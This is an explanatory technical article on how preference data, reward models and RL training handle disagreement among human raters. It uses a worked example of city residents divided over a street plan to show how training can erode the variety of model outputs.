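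The three best teams predicted individual raters' labels first and derived the distributions from those predictions. The winning system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), gained a lot from examples of a rater's earlier labels and almost nothing from demographic information. Another team, with a smaller model, benefited from knowing raters' nationality and ethnicity. Even the winner had limited success with individuals. On irony it was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether these systems can predict new raters' labels.

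A more modest approach is to use models to choose which texts should get more human ratings. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models and people disagree mainly on the texts that also divide people, so a text may be a good candidate for more ratings when a model contradicts its human label.

### From divided raters to a divided public

Raters who share the same values can still disagree because they interpret the prompt differently, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the public holds plural values. Suppose that 100 residents, all of whom hold A, compare two replies to the prompt "Write something about the street plan for Friday's meeting." One reply is a handout and the other is a speech. Fifty residents assume that the user wants a handout and fifty assume a speech, so the vote is evenly split. Then the user adds, "I'll be reading it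 aloud," and all 100 choose the speech, though none of them has changed their mind about the streets. Repeated rating wouldn't have revealed the ambiguity, because each resident could have stuck to the same reading of the prompt.

Agreement among raters can be just as misleading. If a developer recruits five raters from a cycling club, they may all prefer the reply that argues for A, while half the city holds a different view. Recruiting a thousand more club members wouldn't help. Raters may also agree because both replies argue for A and one does it badly. HelpSteer2's raters all lived in the United States, so even perfect agreement among them would be weak evidence about people elsewhere.

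Small numbers add to the problem even when the pool is representative. Three residents picked at random hold the same position with probability

$$0.5^3 + 0.3^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.16,$$

so about one such trio in six would look unanimous. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) gives a real example. The researchers planned to check the quality of their raters' work with 12 items on which earlier raters had agreed unanimously, but the new raters disagreed on these too. People can also agree for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of the same dataset, raters gave the same label but had understood the text differently.

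To support a claim about plural values, a developer would need raters from the reference population, a clear prompt, preferences that stay consistent when raters are asked again, and some evidence that raters chose based on their values rather than on length or layout.

### Keeping individual labels

Many dataset creators combine the ratings of each item into a majority vote or a mean. *Perspectivists* argue that they should publish every rater's label instead. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that labels often differ because the question is subjective or more than one answer is plausible, and that discarding this variation affects training and evaluation as well as the data. Oesterling and colleagues add that a majority vote treats disagreements caused by misunderstandings, unclear rules and minority views alike, and may silence the minority.

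One objection is that some disagreement is error. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, list disagreement between raters among the causes of imperfect reward models, and report that their human raters matched domain experts only about 70% of the time. The objection is strong where an expert can know the right answer, as in medicine or programming. It is much weaker when raters disagree about how long an answer about necklaces should be, because there is no expert to consult.

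Perspectivists can accept the objection, because finding the errors also requires individual labels. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, had four people label 500 items and explain their choices. The same people then judged whether each label and explanation made sense. If nobody accepts an explanation on a second look, including the person who wrote it, the label was probably a mistake. If people still accept explanations for conflicting labels, the item probably has more than one reasonable label.

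To find patterns in raters' labels, Oesterling and colleagues list 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and use a language model to detect which ones occur in each text. For each rater, they then fit a simple rule that predicts an "unsafe" label from the concepts present. In tests on labels produced by language models, these rules were more than 80% accurate. Comparing the rules can show that one rater reacts to any mention of weapons while another doesn't, but it can't show whether the difference comes from a misreading or a conviction.

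Both methods take more work than a majority vote, and VariErr's second round multiplies that work. Publishing the individual labels takes little work by comparison, and anyone can still compute a majority vote from them later.

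## What preference training does with disagreement

Even when a developer keeps every rater's vote, training can nearly eliminate a split between two answers. In the standard recipe, the reward model turns votes into scores, and reinforcement learning then turns scores into probabilities for answers. The scores can still reflect the split, but reinforcement learning can then give one answer nearly all the probability.

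### From votes to scores

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that every answer has a score $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose that 60% of the city's residents prefer a reply arguing for A to one arguing for B. The scores that fit this vote have a gap of

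$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405.$$

The gap preserves the size of the split, because putting 0.405 back into the formula gives 60%. Neither the gap nor the votes show whether residents disagree with each other or individually waver.

Many developers also discard the size of the majority. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that typical datasets reduce several raters' votes on a pair to one majority label. A 60% majority for response A then counts as a 100% win, and training widens the gap between A and B as far as the network and the rest of the data allow.

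### From scores to answers

Reinforcement learning looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize the average score minus a penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* multiplied by a number $\beta$, which sets its weight:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This requires $r(y) - \beta \ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ to have the same value for every answer, which gives

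$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Direct preference optimization aims at the same optimum.

With two answers, the final odds of A against B are the starting odds times $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the resulting shares of A and B:

| Starting model (A/B) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 98/2 |
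| 20/80 | 27/73 | 36/64 | 94/6 |

Only one of the six cells reproduces the residents' split. When the starting model favours A and B equally, $\beta$ acts on the vote shares as sampling temperature acts on probabilities, so a light penalty turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. When the starting model favours B, a heavy penalty leaves B at 73% even though most residents prefer A.

A developer could recover 60/40 from the second starting model by setting $\beta$ to about 0.23. But the right value depends on how the starting model leans, which differs from prompt to prompt, and a training run normally uses one $\beta$ for all prompts.

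### Why the penalty does not preserve variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings the penalty doesn't protect variety, even though it holds the model close to a starting model whose answers vary more. (Mode collapse means that a model's answers repeat one another more often than answers from the distribution it is compared with.) They show that the optimum itself is often concentrated on few answers, in which case even perfect training would produce a repetitive model.

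One cause is the exponential in the formula. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two initially equally likely answers more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. A vote of 51% to 49% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.04, which at the same $\beta$ gives odds of about $2 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. These figures depend on the reward scale, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$.

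The other cause applies when rewards are equal, as they often are in mathematics, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$. So if residents were evenly divided between A and B, and the starting model gave B 80% of the time and A 20%, the optimal model would still give B four times as often as A.

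GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the untrained model already produced more often. The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because it predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s will stay the same.

The path that training takes may explain the rest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained models often settle on a few outcomes even when others earn equal or nearly equal reward. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), crediting Sinha, Elango and Liu, describes the mechanism as a feedback loop in which the answers a model already gives more often receive a stronger learning signal. Suppose a simple model with one adjustable logit per answer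 gives the correct answers 1 and 2 in 40% and 10% of its replies, and wrong answers in the rest. The first update raises the logit for 1 four times as much as the logit for 2, so 1 becomes even more common relative to 2.

A real network may also be unable to represent the optimum exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in that case, training with a small $\beta$ favours whichever available model gives the most valid answers, however far it is from the starting model, and that such models tend to be collapsed.

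*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof rewrites the penalty as an entropy bonus plus a term that favours answers that are likely under the starting model. It then shows that the optimum gives some probability to every answer, provided that the starting model does. This result is correct, but it holds even if an answer's probability is one in $10^{17}$, and no user would ever see that answer.

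GX-Chen and colleagues also found that reversing the two distributions in the penalty changes the optimum, but the new optimum can still be concentrated on one answer, even though many researchers expect this variant to preserve variety. In their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the developer sets a threshold for a good answer. The method then raises the rewards of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, by exactly enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum.

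In the two-number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended questions, a model trained with the better of two versions averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for a standard method. This gain is less certain because the standard errors were about 0.25, and there was no improvement on a measure of difference in meaning.

MARA aims to spread replies evenly over good answers. If A, B and C all pass the threshold, the optimum gives each a third of the replies, a distance of 0.17 from the residents' 50/30/20 split. The optimum would be the same if 90% of residents held A.

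### Three answers and the Borda count

With more than two answers, scores can misrepresent opinion before reinforcement learning begins. Imagine three cities whose residents rank all three positions on the street question:

| Ranking | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| A > C > B | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| B > A > C | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| B > C > A | 30% | 0% | 0% |
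| C > A > B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C > B > A | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Raters who compare two replies at a time reveal only the pairwise shares. Adding up each position's shares against the other two gives the totals in the last row:

| | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices (A/B/C) | 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 | 50/0/50 |
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 80% | 50% |
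| Prefer B to C | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Totals (A, B, C) | 1.1, 0.7, 1.2 | 1.4, 1.2, 0.4 | 1.1, 0.7, 1.2 |

Cities 1 and 2 have the same first choices, but C has the highest total in City 1 and the lowest in City 2. Cities 1 and 3 have identical pairwise shares, but B is the first choice of 30% of residents in City 1 and none in City 3. Any method that learns only from pairwise shares must treat Cities 1 and 3 alike, so it cannot match the first choices of both.

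The totals are a form of the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by how often voters prefer them to the alternatives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry reward models rank answers by Borda count when the votes come from people with different preferences. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score, subject to a small penalty on large scores.

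The theorem concerns the order of the scores. To see what a trained model would do, one can fit Bradley–Terry scores to the pairwise shares and apply the formula for the optimum, starting from equal probabilities. The resulting shares of A, B and C are:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| City 1 or City 3 | 37/21/42 | 20/0/80 |
| City 2 | 51/38/11 | 95/5/0 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the model trained on City 1's votes argues for C in four out of five replies, though only a fifth of residents put C first. The distance between its replies and the residents' first choices is 0.6. At $\beta = 1$, the distance is still 0.22, even though training at that setting reproduced the vote exactly when there were only two answers and the model started evenly split between them.

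Every resident of City 1 ranks C first or second, so choosing C might suit a developer who wants one broadly acceptable answer. But the Borda count can also pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. If 60% of residents ranked the positions A > B > C and 40% ranked them B > C > A, A would beat both rivals by 60% to 40%, but B would have the higher Borda score, 1.4 to A's 1.2.

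Real training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Developers usually compare answers that a model has produced, so they compare common kinds of answer more often than rare ones. This can change the ranking. In City 1, for example, the fitted scores for A and C would be equal if nobody compared B with C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes as developers collect data.

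Siththaranjan and colleagues draw two further consequences from the theorem. The first is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 20% of City 1's residents, all A supporters who rank C second, claimed to prefer B to C. The vote between B and C would become even, C's total would fall to 1.0, and A would come first with 1.1.

The second is that comparisons don't record how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously hurts students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method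 can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affected a vote but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who cast it. To detect it, they propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Another predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

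$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single 60% vote cannot fix these numbers. It fits a difference in means of 0.36 if both standard deviations are 1, and a difference of 1.07 if both are 3. The model has to learn from many comparisons which kinds of answer divide people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from the language model developer Anthropic. Half of its comparisons record which answer was more helpful, and the other half record which was less harmful. The researchers did not give the reward models the criterion used for each comparison. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions in the table score each answer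 by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
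| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new reward models detected the conflict. In the version with a mean and deviation, the text of the answers could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the mixture. The cautious versions preferred fewer harmful answers than the standard model trained on the same data, but without the caution both new models preferred more.

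These are all tests of reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the new scores, so the results don't show what answers it would give. There is also no reason to expect more varied answers, because a cautious score is still one number per answer, and reinforcement learning would concentrate on the answer with the highest score. Suppose a reply arguing for A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a compromise has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their cautious scores are about −1.33 and 0.03, so the model would learn to give the compromise. Accounting for disagreement would make its answer safer, but it might still give that answer every time.

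### Several reward models at once

Halpern and colleagues preserve disagreement by training several reward models and giving each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, reward models with a total weight of 0.6 should score A above B. Developers can then train a separate language model with each reward model. The method requires several votes per pair, but not a record of who cast them.

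Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is provably computationally intractable in general (under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP), but a small set can come close. For an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, a number of reward models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. Developers can also remove reward models with extreme preferences with a limited loss of calibration.

In practice, they train the reward models one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with up to eight reward models. Sets of only two to four had a lower squared error on new prompts than any single reward model that always predicts the majority choice could achieve. This is a low bar, because for a 60% vote such a model predicts 100% and has an error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a gap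 of 0.405 predicts 60% and has no error. The set can offer a way to carry the split through reinforcement learning, because each language model can concentrate on the answer its reward model scores highest while the group as a whole remains divided.

Halpern and colleagues suggest a use for each of the three targets. A system could show answers from all the language models together, choose the one that suits a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. Choosing by preference requires a description of each model's viewpoint, which anonymous votes don't provide.

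Picking at random doesn't guarantee a match with first choices either. For City 1, a set of four reward models is perfectly calibrated if it has the residents' own rankings and weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A set with City 3's rankings is also perfectly calibrated, because the pairwise shares are identical. If every language model gave only its reward model's top answer, half of the second set's answers would favor A, half would favor C, and none would favor B. Their distance from City 1's first choices would be 0.3. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that recovering first choices would require richer data, such as rankings or the best answer out of several.

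Instead of training the separate language models, they had one model write 100 replies to each of 50 prompts and had each reward model rank the replies. The rankings differed within every set, though least for the dataset of Reddit summaries. This is evidence that the reward models have different preferences, but it doesn't show how often trained models would give each answer.

### Changing the raters and the handling of their votes

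Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained language models and compared their answers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five replies to prompts about gender. People rated the replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale. When several people rated the same reply, their scores differed in 85.3% of cases.

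Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings produced answers with a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The groups contributed equal numbers of ratings, so quantity doesn't explain these differences.

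The choice of raters therefore changed the answers. But these scores don't show whether a model reflected the views of the group that trained it, because another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the answers. Black readers might have rated the answers of a model trained on Black participants' ratings higher for emotional awareness than GPT-4o-mini did. Agreement within each group was also low (between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so no group had a single view to reflect.

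Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The paper concludes that disagreement contains useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. But averaging, which also removes the disagreement, did almost as well as keeping every rating, with no clear difference between the two. So the advantage over majority voting may come from the finer detail in graded scores. The poor result for unanimous replies may partly reflect a shortage of data, because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of replies.

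Lower toxicity is a reasonable goal, but it isn't a measure of pluralism. Ali and colleagues tested the models at a sampling temperature of zero, so each model gave only one answer to each prompt. Keeping every rating changed that answer, but the experiment could not have detected whether it also changed how much a model's answers vary.

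## Variety among a model's outputs

To measure output diversity, researchers sample several answers to the same prompt. They may compare the answers' wording or meaning, or count the distinct valid answers, and the measure they choose can affect which of two models looks more varied.

Suppose one model gives ten replies to the street question, all arguing for A: "Expand car-free streets everywhere", "Pedestrianize far more roads", "Let walkers take over downtown", "Widen the no-driving zone", "Push traffic out", "Give avenues back to people", "Fewer vehicles, please", "Reclaim whole neighbourhoods", "Ban motoring across town" and "Yes, extend it citywide". A second model gives three replies: "Expand car-free streets everywhere" (A), "Expand car-free streets, with exemptions" (B) and "Don't expand car-free streets" (C).

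The simplest measure of variety in wording is the share of words that are distinct. The first model never repeats a word, while only 7 of the second model's 13 words are distinct. Longer texts repeat more words by chance, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) divides the number of distinct word sequences by the number expected from random draws. Self-BLEU, another common measure, is the average overlap in phrasing between each answer and the others, so a low value means varied wording.

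To compare meanings, researchers use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained network computes for each text so that similar texts get similar lists. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the usual score is the average distance between pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Comparing embeddings can go wrong on short answers. "Expand car-free streets everywhere" and "Don't expand car-free streets" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close even though they mean opposite things. Karouzos and colleagues therefore add a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Its score is 0 when all the answers imply each other, 1 when they are unrelated, and up to 2 when they contradict each other.

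The last kind of measure needs a set $V$ of valid answers. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, define diversity as

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's valid answers in natural logarithms instead of bits. The numerator is an effective number of answers. It equals 3 when three answers are equally common, and less when one of them dominates.

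| Measure | Ten replies for A | One reply each for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 100% | 54% |
| Contradiction score from an ideal classifier | near 0 | near 2 |
| Effective share of the three positions | 33% | 100% |

Filling in this table doesn't require asking residents for their opinions. The last row requires a list of positions, but not a count of who holds them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that all valid answers are equally preferred, so their score is highest when each position gets an equal share of the model's replies. A model that matched the residents' 50/30/20 split would score 93%, and one that gave each position a third of its replies would score 100%, regardless of the residents' opinions.

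Researchers can also use diversity measures to compare models with people. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compare a model's collision probability (the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same) with that of human answers. They find that some models are over-dispersed, meaning their answers vary more than people's.

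### Where post-training reduces variety

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version after each stage of post-training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The "Think" line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions that two other models had written, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning. The "Instruct" line started from Think's fine-tuned version and continued with 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. "RL-Zero" went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in distance between meanings at each stage, as a percentage of the pre-trained model's diversity:

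| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during fine-tuning on examples, before any training on comparisons between answers. The concentrated optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derived can't explain this loss, because fine-tuning on examples doesn't maximize a reward. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the narrow source of the examples caused it, since a model that imitates two similar teachers will reproduce their habits. Instruct started with Think's losses, and training on broader examples restored a median of 40% of them, so its figure of −38 includes that recovery. Because the two lines differ in their starting points as well as their data, the experiment doesn't isolate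 the effect of the number of teachers.

In other work, models lose diversity later in training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization reduced it. The two findings are compatible if the stage at which diversity falls depends on the data, as the Olmo results suggest.

The Olmo models also show that outputs can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. When Think wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while the distance between meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who only counted distinct phrases would have concluded that training had made the stories more varied.

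Some of the loss in variety was beneficial because it came from wrong answers disappearing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among the correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but was less accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its versions got between 50% and 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

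On questions about values, there is no list of wrong answers to remove. Think lost 78% of its diversity in meaning on prompts from PRISM. The classifier still scored its answers as contradicting each other, but Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether the contradictions reflect several viewpoints or mere inconsistency. They add that a model could keep a high diversity score while losing whole viewpoints, or score low and still express the ones that matter.

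### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore it

Raising the sampling temperature can make a model's outputs more varied, but it also makes invalid outputs more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and found two problems with their next-token probabilities. The first is in *order calibration*, which requires every valid token to be at least as probable as every invalid one. In real models, some invalid tokens are more probable than some valid ones, so a cut-off that excludes the invalid tokens also excludes valid ones. The second is in *shape calibration*, which requires a token's probability to be proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it. Models instead put most of the probability on a few valid tokens, followed by a very long tail. A higher temperature moves probability into the tail, but much of it goes to invalid tokens because there are so many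 of them.

Small losses compound, so a cut-off that keeps 90% of the valid continuations at every token leaves only 12% of the valid answers reachable after 20 tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove a limit on the diversity that temperature allows when order is perfect. They assume that a token's probability falls by a constant factor with each rank, and that all valid answers have the same length and offer the same number of choices at each position. As the tolerated share of invalid answers approaches zero, the upper limit on diversity approaches $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of positions with more than one valid token. With ten such positions, that is less than 0.1%.

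Sometimes a change in sampling can recover the missing answers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, a cut-off based only on the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full diversity with no invalid answers. The model had ranked the valid tokens first but given them very unequal probabilities. No such count is available for an open question like the one about the streets. The experiments don't show which stage of training makes the probabilities so uneven.

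### Asking for an answer in JSON

Asking for a reply in a particular format can also reduce the variety of answers. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave each of 44 models 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", four times in ordinary chat and four times with a request to reply in JSON, a data format that programs read. For the prompt "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies in ordinary chat to 64% in JSON, and the number of distinct words fell from 52 to 36.

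These figures pool the replies of all the models. Within a single model, the ratio of distinct answers to samples fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39, or from about 1.7 distinct answers in four samples to about 1.6. So the collapse in the title is mostly a convergence between models, and we can learn little from it about how much one model's answers to one prompt vary. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, never named cerulean as a colour in chat but named it every time in JSON.

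Parikh measured convergence by how surprising each answer was, in bits, given the answers of the other 43 models. The average fell from 1.80 to 1.58. Only six models individually showed a statistically significant change, all towards the common answer. XML, another format that models often use to communicate with software, had a similar effect. Two other data formats had no reliable effect, and plain square brackets slightly increased the variety. The pattern suggests that training for tool use is a cause, though Parikh thinks that the pre-training text contributes too. The study compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether either set of answers is closer to what people would say. Still, the result is a reason for caution when simulating a survey with a dozen models and collecting the replies in JSON.

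### Training on rare good answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method of Lanchantin and colleagues that the first section mentioned, changes which pairs of answers a model learns from. For each training prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The developer chooses a percentage $\rho$. Answers whose scores lie within $\rho$ of the top of the range form the chosen set, and those within $\rho$ of the bottom form the rejected set.
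3. The algorithm takes the rarest answer from the chosen set and the most common one from the rejected set.
4. Direct preference optimization trains the model to favour the first over the second.

An answer can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are infrequent, or because another language model judges it to be rare. When $\rho$ is zero, the method reduces to the usual comparison of the best answer with the worst.

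Suppose the pool for the street question contains ten replies. Those for A score 10, 9, 8, 3 and 2, those for B score 8, 7.5 and 1, the only one for C scores 7, and a gibberish reply scores 0. The usual method would train the model to prefer the best reply for A to the gibberish. With $\rho$ at 30% and rarity judged by position, DivPO would train it to prefer the reply for C, chosen from the six that score at least 7, to a weak reply for A, chosen from the four that score 3 or less. It would pick the same pair whether 1% or 60% of the city held C.

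Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on inventing personas, with 10,000 outputs from each model. On average, 24% of the original Llama model's valid answers were distinct. Ordinary preference training with fresh samples at each step reduced this to 9%, while DivPO in the same setting raised it to 54%. The DivPO model's answers included about 5,200 different first names.

In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's lists had 74.6% more distinct words than those from ordinary preference training, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. Raising $\rho$ increases variety but lowers quality. When the word lists served as seeds for full stories, raising it from 1% to 50% increased the number of distinct words from 709 to 921 and lowered the quality score from 0.164 to 0.153.

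The quality scores came from a reward model. Neither task used a distribution of human opinions, and it is hard to say what one would be for story words.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method from 2025 that requires no training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The model might give one joke a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25, and a program then draws one from the list at random. The idea is that a model that keeps giving the same joke when asked for one has to write different jokes when asked for five.

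Its inventors blame the favourite on *typicality bias*, raters' preference for familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues summarize the evidence: raters tend to choose the answer to which a pre-trained model gives the higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. The effect on training follows from the formula for the optimum in the last section. Suppose that several answers are equally good, but that raters' votes add a bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to each score, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Then

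$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, every probability is squared before rescaling, which has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature. More accurate reward models wouldn't help, because the bias is in the votes. The argument applies only to preference training, so it can't explain why Olmo's Think line lost variety in the stage before that.

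Asking a model for one answer at a time can produce very little variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered 20 opinion-survey questions as five personas each, 50 times per question-persona pair. In 57 of the 100 pairs, it gave the same answer all 50 times. In a separate test, the targets were mixtures of answers, such as 30% of one and 70% of another, but for every target, more than 94% of the model's replies were the same answer.

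A list avoids this problem, but it is less clear whether asking for probabilities adds anything. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions, and measured the share of valid answers each produced. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 77.6% under the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and 92.8% under the plain request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89.3% and 92.4%. Much of the gap comes from where the instruction was placed. When both requests were in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly for GPT-4o, from 76.3%, and by six points for Llama. Both methods ask for a list, so these results don't weaken the case for lists over repeated single answers.

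Neither the method nor coverage of valid answers requires a distribution of human opinions. If a model wrote "A: 0.5, B: 0.3, C: 0.2" for the street question, sampling from that list would reproduce the city's split, but only because the model happened to write the right numbers. The model generates these numbers as text, so somebody would have to check them against a survey.

### Views that raters never see

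Output diversity affects how much disagreement raters can express, because a model usually writes the answers they compare, and they can't vote for a view it leaves out. If a model argues for view C in 1% of its replies, a set of four independent samples includes C about 4% of the time. Residents who hold C would nearly always be choosing between answers they disagree with, so their votes would reveal very little about what they want.

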